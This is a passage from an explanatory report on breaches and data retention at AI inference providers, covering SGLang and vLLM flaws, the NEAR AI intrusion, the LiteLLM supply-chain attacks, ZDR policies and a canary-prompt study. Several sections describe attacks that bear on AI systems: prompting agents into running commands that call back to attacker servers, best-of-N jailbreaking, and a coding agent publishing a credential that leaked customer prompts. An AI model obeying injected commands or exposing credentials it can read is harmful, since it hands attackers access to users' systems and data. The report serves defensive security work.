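An engine's web server accepts prompts on one route and usually has others that let administrators replace weights, load adapters or read the server's settings. Weight-update routes are mainly useful in training, where a program keeps sending new weights to a running engine. A host that serves a fixed model rarely needs them.

SGLang has separate keys for customers and administrators. CERT/CC found that if an operator set only the administrator's key, one status route would give API keys to anyone who asked. If the operator set no keys, a remote attacker could make the server send out all the model's weights. This leak is harmless if the model is public but serious if a customer has paid to fine-tune it.

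Setting a key doesn't help if an attacker can get around the check. Vulners' *CVE-2026-48746* describes such a flaw in vLLM versions 0.3.0 to 0.21.0. vLLM used the requested address to decide whether the caller needed a key, but the web software had rebuilt that address partly from a header the caller writes. A caller could therefore make a protected route look like an unprotected one. Providers that relied on vLLM's key alone, without their own gateway in front of it, had no second check.

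### Images that the server fetches

Many models accept images, and some servers let a customer send a link instead of an image file. The server then downloads the image from inside the provider's network. If it doesn't restrict the links, a customer can point it at an internal address, such as the cloud service that gives each machine its credentials. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. CERT/CC's July advisory includes a case in SGLang that also let an attacker read files on the server.

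Action1 gives this flaw a severity of 6.5, far below the 9.8 for the weight-loading flaw. A hosted provider could reasonably rank them in the opposite order. A careful provider blocks outside access to the weight-loading route, but it has to keep the chat route open to customers, so anyone with an ordinary account could send the link.

Checking the text of a link isn't enough, because a harmless-looking domain name can lead to an internal address and an outside website can redirect the server to one. It is safer to download images in a separate process that can't reach the internal network, or to accept only images that customers upload.

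### Internal messages that trust the network

The processes inside an engine also accept messages from one another, often without checking who sent them. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* describes how outsiders can exploit one of these connections. If an operator uses SGLang's multimodal runtime and sets the server to accept connections from any network, the scheduler also becomes reachable, and anyone who can connect to it can run code on the machine. A second flaw lets an attacker write files. An attacker can exploit the third through the ordinary generation route if the operator has turned on an option that accepts custom code for adjusting the model's choice of tokens.

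Antiproof rates the two code-execution flaws at 9.8. Those scores assume the preconditions hold, so an operator can learn more from the list of settings than from the scores. SGLang had not released an official patch when Antiproof published.

Unsafe messaging code has also spread between engines through copying. The security company Oligo traced one example in its ShadowMQ research, published in November 2025. Oligo had earlier found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickled objects over an unauthenticated connection made with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Meta fixed the problem in 2024. Oligo then found almost the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. SGLang's developers credited vLLM as the source in a comment in the file, and Modular had borrowed from both.

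Fixing the original code doesn't fix copies of it in other engines, and an advisory usually covers only one product. When Oligo published its findings, vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular had dealt with the problem, but Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fix was incomplete. An operator who reads an advisory about another engine should look for the same code in its own engine.

The most heavily exploited interface of this kind belongs to Ray, which spreads Python programs over many machines and which some hosts use to run large models. The interface accepts jobs, meaning code to run, and Ray's developers say operators should keep it on a tightly controlled network. Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* describes how the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign used clusters whose owners had left the interface open to the internet. The attackers first submitted a test job that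 contacted a server they controlled, to confirm that the cluster would run their code. Later jobs counted the cluster's processors and searched it for cloud and database credentials. To spread their malware, the attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run a job on every machine. This required no further flaw, and the traffic between machines would have looked like normal Ray traffic.

### The intrusion at NEAR AI

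NEAR AI runs open models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), but the intruder managed to run code inside one of them.

The attacker combined two faults to get in. SGLang has a weight-update route that can execute data it receives as code, and Miller found that NEAR's published configurations had never set the administrator password that should protect it. NEAR's proxy kept the route from being directly open to the internet, but a bug in the proxy let an outside request through. Between 6 and 8 November, the attacker used this bug to reach an administrative route and ran malicious code.

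According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, the intruder moved from that inference server into other infrastructure. What the company confirmed varies a lot in seriousness:

- The intruder downloaded the email addresses and names of about 100 users from a system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR had already deprecated. Some of the records included plans and balances.
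- The intruder accessed 18 customers' agents on an old deployment outside the protected environment, and retrieved their chat histories, settings and logs.
- Two customers' API keys were in logs that the intruder could see.
- On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests passing through the compromised server, including those in confidential mode.

The last item affects the product's main promise and is the hardest to measure, because an intruder who reads prompts in memory may leave no record of which ones. NEAR found no sign that the intruder had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files, but that doesn't show whether the intruder read live requests.

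NEAR revoked all active sessions and administrative credentials, replaced the agents' tokens, took Private Chat offline and fixed SGLang on all its inference servers. It also reported the flaw to SGLang's developers and contacted the users whose data it knew the intruder had accessed. According to The Block, NEAR also paused access to its cloud service during the investigation. NEAR published a fairly specific report the day after the last known access.

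NEAR's report correctly attributes the breach to a vulnerability in SGLang, but it doesn't mention the missing password, which was NEAR's responsibility. CERT/CC had warned in July about SGLang's unauthenticated routes, including a similar one for updating weights, and had advised operators to restrict access and disable routes they didn't use.

Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing NEAR's software images as a volunteer since July and came close to finding the whole problem. Miller reports that Teemoon flagged in August that SGLang's control routes needed no password, and noted in September that only NEAR's proxy kept outside requests away from those routes. Teemoon acknowledges that its audits missed both steps of the attack, which relied on the bug in the proxy and the route's ability to run code.

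The reviews already justified setting a password, even though nobody had shown a complete attack. When an unauthenticated control route has only one barrier in front of it, an operator can fix that without knowing how the barrier will fail. The reviews were also public, so an attacker could have read them as easily as NEAR's staff could. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the shared software underneath such services, from 2025, and of no bug bounty that covers any private inference provider.

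### LiteLLM in March

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March 2026. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, so the malicious version could read the secrets on the build machine, including the tokens LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.

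Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the attackers changed existing version labels in a Trivy repository to point to the malicious release. A project that asked for the same label could therefore receive different code from one day to the next. To prevent this, a build has to name the exact fingerprint of the code it expects.

TeamPCP used the tokens on 24 March to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were online for about 40 minutes. Both contained code that searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to servers), Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and any secrets in environment variables, then sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. The second version also added a file that ran whenever Python started, even in a program that didn't use LiteLLM. Hudson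 Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* adds that the malware tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor that uninstalling the package didn't remove.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file again, and so on until one user's computer ran out of memory. The user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed online much longer.

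LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, was safe because it fixed the version of each dependency. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM from PyPI without specifying a version, or had used another tool that did so for them. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, lists DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among the AI development tools that could install LiteLLM this way, so some victims may not have chosen to use it.

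### How many victims were LiteLLM's?

In August, Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files of stolen data. It linked 118,829 of them, which were dumps from build machines, to 2,488 corporate domains. Hudson Rock's co-founder attributed the whole collection to the 40 minutes when LiteLLM was compromised. Another security company, CloudSEK, examined a similar collection and counted just over 2,500 organisations.

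The wider Trivy campaign accounts for nearly all of these. SOCRadar found that 95 percent of the organisations were already in the data before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared, and SecurityWeek's *Trivy, Not LiteLLM Behind the 2,500 Org Compromise* reports the same figure. The remaining organisations, about 125, first appear afterwards.

The figure of 125 is a rough estimate of LiteLLM's victims, but a much better one than 2,500. Some of the 125 may have been late victims of the poisoned Trivy scanner, and some of the earlier 95 percent may also have installed LiteLLM. LiteLLM was itself one of Trivy's victims.

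The larger totals do not count break-ins either. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stresses that CloudSEK's figures are not a victim count. A stolen password may have expired or opened only a test system. It is also difficult to tell whose data a file contains. One file contained a SiriusXM email address, but its server names pointed to AdsWizz, a subsidiary. On the other hand, many files have no identifiable owner, so some affected organisations are missing from the totals and may not know they were affected.

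### LiteLLM again in October

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system. *April Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaffer) describes separate environments for different stages of the build, with fewer secrets in each, so that one compromised tool could no longer read them all. This was a sensible response to the Trivy attack, but the next attacker got in with an administrator's credentials.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's own analysis. On 27 May, somebody added a file to a public repository that contained the master key to one of LiteLLM's experimental systems. The team noticed and flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, with access to every repository. From there the attacker stole the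 tokens of two engineers.

LiteLLM had required an account locked to one device to approve releases. Earlier in the week of the attack, it relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to trigger the release of the malicious version, 1.107.0, and another to approve it.

This time the official Docker images were affected too. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious build was on PyPI for 104 minutes on 21 October, and that several Docker tags, including "latest", delivered it for over two and a half hours. PyPI recorded about 49,000 downloads, but many of those came from automated systems, so the number of affected companies is probably far smaller.

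The malware searched the gateway's database for the provider keys stored there. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed the malicious release. A customer who checked only the signature would have accepted it. The project has since stopped using a stored signing key, which reduces the risk of key theft, but a compromised pipeline could still sign whatever it builds. A customer who checked the build record might have noticed that it named the source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm.

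Short exposures can affect many companies because build machines install packages all day. If a company runs r builds an hour at random times and always takes the newest version, the chance that at least one build falls within an exposure of w hours is

1 − e^(−rw)

With ten builds a day, the chance that at least one runs during the period is about 24 percent for the 40 minutes in March and 51 percent for the 104 minutes in October.

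### What attackers did to Wiz's decoys

For 90 days, Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building AI agents, and recorded what attackers did to them. The findings help explain why gateways such as LiteLLM attract so much attention, since one LiteLLM server can hold keys for every model provider its owner uses, along with cloud permissions and connections to internal databases or code. An intruder who breaks into that server can therefore get into many others.

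Wiz saw three patterns of attack. The first targeted LiteLLM's support for MCP, a protocol through which AI agents use outside tools. When LiteLLM couldn't validate a caller's token, it treated the caller as a user with no restrictions instead of refusing the request. Another flaw was in a function for testing new tools, which ran whatever command a tool's settings contained. Attackers used it to start a cryptocurrency miner, made the test appear to succeed and then deleted the installation files. This attack needed no login when combined with a flaw in Starlette, a web library that vLLM also uses.

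In the second pattern, attackers sent prompts to AI agents, hoping an agent would run a command for them. They couldn't see the agent's output, so the command made it contact a server they controlled. If it did, they knew the agent had run the command. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, but worked out what they probably contained from the processes that followed.

The third pattern came after a break-in. Attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the program's memory because it wasn't in any file on the disk. They also asked the model behind the gateway to name itself, which would help them decide whether to steal the key or use up the owner's quota. One attacker hid a miner in a folder named after the settings folder of the coding agent Claude Code, which an administrator would expect to see on an AI server.

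Wiz doesn't say how many attacks it recorded, so the study can't show which pattern is most common. It does show that some attackers know this software well. Keeping a key off the disk may not protect it from someone who can run code in the same process.

### Matching controls to the ways in

| Way in | Main control | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation | Formats that carry only data, with no fallback to pickle | Code in other parts of a model, such as its chat template |
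| Open administrative routes | A private control network and a separate administrator's login, with unused routes off | An intruder who already has an administrator's credentials |
| Links to images | A separate downloader that can't reach internal addresses | Flaws in the software that decodes the image |
| Trusting internal messages | Connections limited to named machines, with a check on each sender | A compromised machine that is allowed to send messages |
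| Copied code | A search for the same flaw whenever another engine has an advisory | Flaws that nobody has reported in any engine |
| Poisoned packages | Builds pinned to exact fingerprints, and a delay before taking new releases | A malicious release that goes unnoticed for longer than the delay |

A private control network would probably have protected NEAR AI best. If the engine's administrative routes listen on a separate network that the customer-facing proxy can't reach, a bug in the proxy doesn't expose them. An administrator's password would have been easier to add and might have been enough, but vLLM's bypass is a good reason not to rely on a password alone.

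A one-day delay before installing new versions would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. But Wiz warns that attackers start using a flaw as soon as its fix appears in public code, so the same delay can leave a server open to a known attack. It makes sense to delay routine updates and have somebody review urgent security fixes by hand. A company that has installed a malicious version has to replace every credential the machine could read, since removing the package doesn't recover any it already sent out.

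Two further controls limit the damage whichever way an intruder gets in. The first is to give each machine only the credentials it needs. An inference server that has already loaded its weights shouldn't need a key to the company's code, and a build step that scans for vulnerabilities shouldn't be able to publish a release. LiteLLM's experimental system needed permission to propose code changes, but its token gave it control of every repository.

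The second is outbound filtering, which blocks a server from contacting any address that isn't on an approved list. This suits inference servers because they mostly answer connections that others open. It would have stopped the March malware from reaching its lookalike domain, and would stop a typical miner from reporting to its owner. It works less well on build machines, which have to reach public code sites. SOCRadar tells victims of the March campaign to search for GitHub repositories with certain names, which suggests that the attackers also sent stolen data through GitHub, which most build machines' filters would allow.

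## What do providers store, and what does zero data retention cover?

OpenAI and Anthropic keep most API prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and Google keeps them for 55 days on one of its services. Zero data retention (ZDR) mainly removes the log that providers keep to detect abuse. It often excludes saved conversations, uploaded files and some of the newest models, and it can't protect requests from an intruder who reads them as they arrive.

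### Where prompts persist

An intruder may find copies of the same prompt in several places:

- Abuse-monitoring logs. Automated classifiers, and sometimes staff, check these for banned uses. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for API prompts and answers. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini Developer API. On its cloud platform, Google may keep prompts that its classifiers flag for up to 90 days.
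- Debugging samples. Engineers use real requests to reproduce faults. If a Google Cloud customer lets a model look things up in Google Maps, Google stores the prompt and answer for 30 days and may use them for debugging. The customer can't turn this off, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.
- Conversation features. Some APIs store a conversation so that the customer's app can continue it later. OpenAI's Conversations endpoint keeps the text until the customer deletes it.
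- Caches. A provider may keep a prompt's KV cache for up to a day.
- Error logs and traces. A trace records the steps an agent took, including any passwords it read. In October 2026, attackers used a contractor's leaked key to take old traces from shared storage at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Credentials in the traces then helped them get further in, according to 一色, in *Claude Code「今後確認しない」の意外なワナ*.
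- Analytics and monitoring services. A provider or its customer may send records to another company, which keeps them on its own terms.
- Backups. A backup made on Monday still holds a prompt that the provider deletes on Tuesday, so customers should ask whether a stated retention period includes backups.
- Legal holds. A court or an investigation can make a provider keep data past its normal deletion date.

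A provider that promises not to train on prompts may still store them. Since March 2023, OpenAI hasn't trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in, but it still logs that data.

### What the policies cover

Customers of the large developers usually need permission for ZDR. OpenAI requires approval, and Anthropic arranges ZDR through its sales team, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Mistral tells customers to give a reason, which it may reject, according to its *Zero data retention*. Google approves ZDR for each Gemini Developer API project, according to *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*. Two hosts of open-weight models store less by default. Together AI turns ZDR on by default for new organisations, according to its *Zero data retention*, and DigitalOcean stores no agent inputs or outputs on its own infrastructure.

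| Provider and date of policy | Stored by default | Outside ZDR, or needing a further step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 6 November 2026 | Abuse logs for up to 30 days, and Responses API data for at least 30 | Saved conversations, files, batch jobs and fine-tuning; images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic, 10 November 2026 | API prompts and answers for up to 30 days | Fable and Mythos models, unless Anthropic agrees; files, batch jobs and code execution; flagged sessions for up to two years |
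| Google Cloud, 29 November 2026 | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days, for customers on the standard online terms | Google Search and Maps lookups; saved interactions; caches in durable storage |
| Gemini Developer API, 28 May 2026 | Prompts and answers for 55 days | Google Search and Maps lookups for 30 days; files and caches that the customer creates |
| Together AI, November 2026 | Nothing for new organisations | Requests sent before the customer enabled ZDR |
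| DigitalOcean, 22 April 2026 | No agent inputs or outputs | Models that other companies run, on their own terms |

Providers don't agree on whether a cache counts as retention. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI may keep encrypted KV caches on its GPU machines' local storage for up to 24 hours, while Anthropic holds them only in memory. Google also keeps caches in memory at first, but some of its models move cache data to durable storage when memory runs out. A customer whose rules forbid storage at rest has to turn that off. Anthropic excludes message threads from ZDR, although it keeps them only in encrypted memory and deletes them within an hour of their last use. Since a KV cache carries the content of the prompt, customers should ask where and for how long a provider keeps their text in any form.

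A customer can also send data outside ZDR by accident. If a developer with an Anthropic ZDR agreement starts using batch jobs, the API accepts them and keeps the data for 29 days. Under Anthropic's arrangement for US health data, by contrast, requests for most ineligible features return an error. OpenAI overrides requests to store data on two of its main endpoints, but other endpoints can still store it. A customer could block the ineligible features at its own gateway.

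New defaults can also create new copies. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the developer and are separate from the abuse logs. These logs are on by default for ordinary Gemini API calls in billing-enabled projects created since 26 October 2026, but the project's owner can turn them off.

Retention terms for the same model can differ between platforms. OpenAI's approval of ZDR for its own API doesn't apply to OpenAI models on Google Cloud. For the GPT families it classes as "Advanced AI", Google by default logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Google's documents are inconsistent about where these logs are stored. One lists the customer's chosen region and another lists the United States, a difference that could matter a great deal to a European customer.

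Google even applies the ZDR label to some stored text. For a version of Gemini 4 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment. If the customer has a negotiated master agreement, Google considers these logs consistent with ZDR because its staff have no right to review them. This may protect well against curious staff, but an intruder in the customer's environment could still read any logged prompts and answers.

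By default, Together AI no longer stores prompts and answers or uses them to improve its products. *Privacy and security* describes the old default, under which the company stored them and could use them for that purpose. Customers who joined under the old default need to check their settings and delete what Together has already stored. Enabling zero data retention (ZDR) disables passthrough models, for which Together forwards requests to another company.

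All these terms are promises, and the customer usually can't see whether the company keeps them. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that some of the prompts exposed in Moore's canary study were flagged for ZDR.

### The leak at Together AI

Together AI leaked prompts that it had deliberately stored. Its *Security event* (2026), published on 21 November, reports that the leak affected some of the prompts sent to its shared inference service in June and July.

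*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fuller account. Together had collected samples of requests to three open-weight models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July. The company says the collection was authorised and was for software testing. It kept the samples in a private Hugging Face repository.

An AI coding agent working on xorl, Together's public GitHub project, committed a credential that gave access to the private repository. Together's automated scanning found the credential and the company reversed the change, but an intruder had already copied the credential and used it to download the samples.

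The intruder then searched the prompts for credentials to other services and tested whether they worked. Five of the tested credentials were Moore's canaries. When Together published its account, it was still checking whether the samples also contained working credentials or sensitive personal information. It had hired a forensic firm, was working with the police and planned to contact affected customers directly. 一色 notes that Together hasn't disclosed how long the credential was exposed or how many customers were affected.

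Together has found no reason to think the intruder shared the data, and understands that the samples have been deleted. But nobody can verify that an intruder has deleted every copy. Customers who sent credentials to those models in June or July should replace them without waiting for the review.

Together is moving to credentials that expire quickly or give access to less, checking every proposed code change for credentials, revising how its staff use coding agents, and turning on ZDR for new accounts. Checking changes before publication should help, because the scanner worked this time but was too late. The new ZDR default protects against more kinds of mistake, because nobody can leak a sample that Together never stored. Existing customers who had prompt storage on have to enable ZDR themselves.

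Other companies' coding agents also leave credentials in public places. The security company Apiiro found credentials in Claude Code settings files in 1,122 public GitHub repositories, 一色 reports. A provider that lets an agent write public code should therefore assume that the agent may publish any credential it can read.

### What 302.ai, Vyro and Mixpanel exposed

Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a storage container on Microsoft's Azure cloud, belonging to the Hong Kong aggregator 302.ai, that anyone on the internet could open without a credential. It held 17.6 million files totaling 22.72 terabytes. Images, video and audio took up almost all the space, but the container also held more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers, the model used, times and costs. Some logs included home addresses and birth dates. Others came from businesses, including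 a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot.

Cybernews found the container in early August 2026, and 302.ai closed it about a month later, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. Cybernews had no evidence that anybody had stolen the files. It isn't known how long the files had been exposed before August.

Vyro, a Pakistani company that makes the apps ImagineArt, Chatly and Chatbotx, left a log server open in 2025. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* reports that the server exposed 116 gigabytes of logs as the apps wrote them. The logs contained users' prompts and bearer tokens, which authenticate whoever holds them. An attacker could have used a token to take over an account and read its whole chat history, including conversations much older than the logs.

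The server held only two to seven days of logs at a time, but search engines for internet-connected devices had listed it in mid-February, and Cybernews discovered it on 22 April. Anyone who copied the logs every two days in between could have collected more than two months of prompts. Deleting logs quickly therefore protects much less against an intruder who keeps returning than against one who copies the logs once.

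ZDR covers prompts and answers but not account data, so it wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's Mixpanel incident. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used its API website. In November 2025, an attacker exported a dataset from Mixpanel containing API customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and user or organisation IDs. According to OpenAI, it contained no prompts, API keys, passwords or payment details. The main danger was therefore phishing, since an email that includes a customer's real organisation ID looks convincing. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel in response.

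### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles.

The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers. It didn't affect API customers using ZDR endpoints, whose prompts and answers OpenAI hadn't logged and couldn't recover. A 30-day deletion promise wouldn't have given those customers the same protection, because a court can suspend the deletion of stored text.

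OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside. In November, Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. The conversations came from consumer accounts, not the API. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Even with names and email addresses removed, people sometimes describe their jobs, illnesses and families in enough detail for a reader to recognise them.

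### How many prompts can an intruder reach?

Suppose a host receives a million requests a day, saves 1 percent of them for debugging and deletes each sample after 30 days. Once this has been running for a month, the host is storing

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 30 = 300,000 prompts

An intruder with the right credential, like the one at Together, could download all of them at once.

Now suppose the host stores nothing and each request takes ten seconds. The number of requests in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes:

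(1,000,000 / 86,400) × 10 ≈ 116

An intruder who sees the system for a moment gets about 116 prompts instead of 300,000. But one who can read all the live traffic for a day sees all one million prompts, and passes 300,000 after a little over seven hours. The Block reports that NEAR AI's intruder had this kind of access in November, though on only one server. If the host in this example spread its traffic evenly over 50 servers, an intruder on one of them would see 20,000 prompts a day.

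ZDR therefore helps most against leaked credentials and brief break-ins. It also protects data sent before a break-in, because an intruder who arrives in November can't read what a customer sent in October. Quick detection matters more against an intruder who stays on a live server unnoticed.

If the host kept every request's KV cache for 24 hours, it would hold the content of up to a million prompts, more than three times as many as the debugging store. Real caches usually discard much of this sooner, and encryption can make the rest hard to use. Still, a host that deletes all its logs could store more customer text than customers would expect from its ZDR label.

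### Is the safety benefit worth the exposure?

The main safety argument for keeping logs is that some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look like ordinary work until a classifier examines many requests together.

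For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, including for customers that had ZDR. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These controls reduce the risk from insiders, but an intruder could still steal the stored text, or a court could demand it.

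OpenAI agrees that some serious risks appear only across several requests, but proposes a different way to look for them. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related requests while the text stays in customer-controlled storage. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI learns its type and severity but doesn't see the text. The customer can choose to share more, for example to appeal a decision.

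Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September after business customers objected to compulsory retention, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). As of 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still requires at least 30 days' retention by default, with a temporary ZDR option for eligible customers while the new system is introduced. Even with ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

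OpenAI's commitment has limits too. The company can withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers after notifying them in writing. It may then keep their text in encrypted logs that staff can review only if the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

Moving the logs to customers' own storage doesn't reduce the amount of stored text, and it gives a customer that previously had zero data retention and kept no logs a new store to defend. But an intruder has to break into each customer's storage separately instead of finding everyone's prompts in one place. A customer who is the attacker may be harder to catch because they control the evidence, so the system has to detect missing or altered records.

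Neither company's explanation includes the number of attacks that a month of logs reveals but checks on single requests would miss. Without that number, it's hard to tell whether 30 days is the right period or whether a week would do nearly as well. Some retention still seems justified for closed frontier models, because an attacker cut off by the developer has no other way to use the model.

Logs can also help after a breach. Together can examine its samples to learn whose information the intruder took, while NEAR AI could only report that someone might have watched requests on a given day. But a provider can do most of this without keeping the text. If it recorded the time, account and server for each request, it could tell customers which of their requests were at risk, and customers that keep their own copies could check what those requests contained. Google already keeps token counts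 and response times for OpenAI models on its cloud when ZDR is on.

A provider that hosts open-weight models has a weaker case for keeping everyone's prompts, because an attacker it bans can go to another host or download the same model and run it without monitoring. The provider still has reasons to look for stolen keys and attacks on its own systems, but it can do much of that with request records and samples of suspicious traffic that it deletes soon after.

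## Where does a request go when it passes through aggregators and resellers?

A request that goes through an aggregator may reach three or more companies, each of which can read the whole prompt. The customer's privacy setting affects which host the aggregator chooses, but it doesn't control what that host does with the prompt or who receives it next. Moore's canary study, which ran from July to November 2026, found attackers stealing prompts from three providers, resellers reading their customers' prompts, and companies that apparently ignored privacy settings.

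### How an aggregator chooses a host

An aggregator first rules out hosts that don't meet the customer's conditions, then favours those that are cheap, fast and available.

OpenRouter lets customers restrict which hosts receive a request based on how those hosts handle data, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). If a request sets `zdr` to true, OpenRouter sends it only to endpoints labeled ZDR (zero data retention). If it sets `data_collection` to `deny` instead of the default, `allow`, OpenRouter excludes hosts that may store data. A separate account setting excludes hosts that train on prompts, but not those that only store them.

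A simplified router shows what a flag does. Suppose it looks only at price, and gives each host a share of requests in proportion to 1/c², where c is the host's price:

share of host i = (1/cᵢ²) / (1/c₁² + 1/c₂² + … + 1/cₙ²)

If three hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, they get about 73, 18 and 8 percent of the requests. If the $1 host has no ZDR label, requests with the ZDR flag can't go there, so the other two hosts split them 69 to 31, and the average price rises from $1.35 to $2.31. A real router also considers speed and failures, but the flag still removes hosts according to their labels, so it doesn't help if a label is wrong.

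When a router retries a failed request with another provider, both companies may receive the prompt. In the OpenRouter samples that Walker analysed, about 7 percent of requests failed at the first provider tried. Some of those providers probably received the whole prompt before returning an error. The router then sent it to another company, and the customer got one normal answer.

### How a privacy flag gets lost

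Every company on the route has to decrypt the prompt to handle it, but they don't necessarily pass on the customer's zero data retention (ZDR) flag. Moore told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The flag is an instruction to the aggregator, which then calls the host from its own account, on whatever terms the two companies have agreed. If the host passes the request on, the next company sees a request from the host's account and may never learn that the original customer asked for ZDR.

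A host can forward requests by mistake. ENTER.CO reports that Novita, a host on OpenRouter, had a routing error that sent some requests for MiniMax's models to the API run by MiniMax, the Chinese company that develops them. The error lasted from 28 May to 11 November 2026, and some of the requests had come through OpenRouter. Any customer who had chosen Novita to keep prompts away from MiniMax would have had trouble noticing the error, since the answers came from the same family of models either way.

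Atlas Cloud, a US company, forwarded requests to MiniMax deliberately. It told Reuters that it had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid processing customers' data in China, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. But MiniMax ran the systems in Singapore, so it could still read the prompts.

### How the canary study worked

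Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services and published the results on 19 November. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including Amazon keys for empty accounts that logged all activity. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the team could trace any use of a secret to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

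The team also mapped the routes that requests took, in two ways. Each request included a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and when it did so. They also sent slightly faulty requests. When a host rejected one, each router on the way back wrapped the host's error message in its own, and the layers showed which systems had handled the request.

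This produced a map of about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included an unidentified system. Some of those systems may belong to undisclosed companies, but others could be a known host's image downloader at an unfamiliar address. The map could also miss a company that forwards requests without fetching images or changing error messages. The routes with unidentified systems are a good reason to ask hosts questions, but their number isn't a count of hidden resellers.

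### The three break-ins

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the earliest of the three provider breaches dates from mid-July, and that none of the providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them.

In the largest breach, thieves took a couple of hundred Amazon keys in late October. Moore's team had sent each key only once, to one provider. The thieves copied every request the team sent during a few short periods. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag.

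The thieves searched the accounts for stored files and other secrets, tried to switch on models in Amazon Bedrock, and tried to add their own users, which would have let them keep access after the owner cancelled the stolen key. Their interest in Bedrock suggests that they were partly after free computing time, like the key thieves who run LLMjacking schemes.

Secrets sent to two of the providers turned up together, almost immediately, on one rented server. Dragos concluded that the same attacker had probably broken into both. The published evidence doesn't rule out that the attacker instead broke into a supplier both providers used.

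This attacker started using ARTEX on 1 November, but only to confirm that keys it already held still worked, so the thefts began without it. Only a small fraction of the traffic carried the name ARTEX or Kali Linux, a system for security testing, so a defender who searches logs for those names would miss most of the activity.

### Why rejected requests point to the entrance

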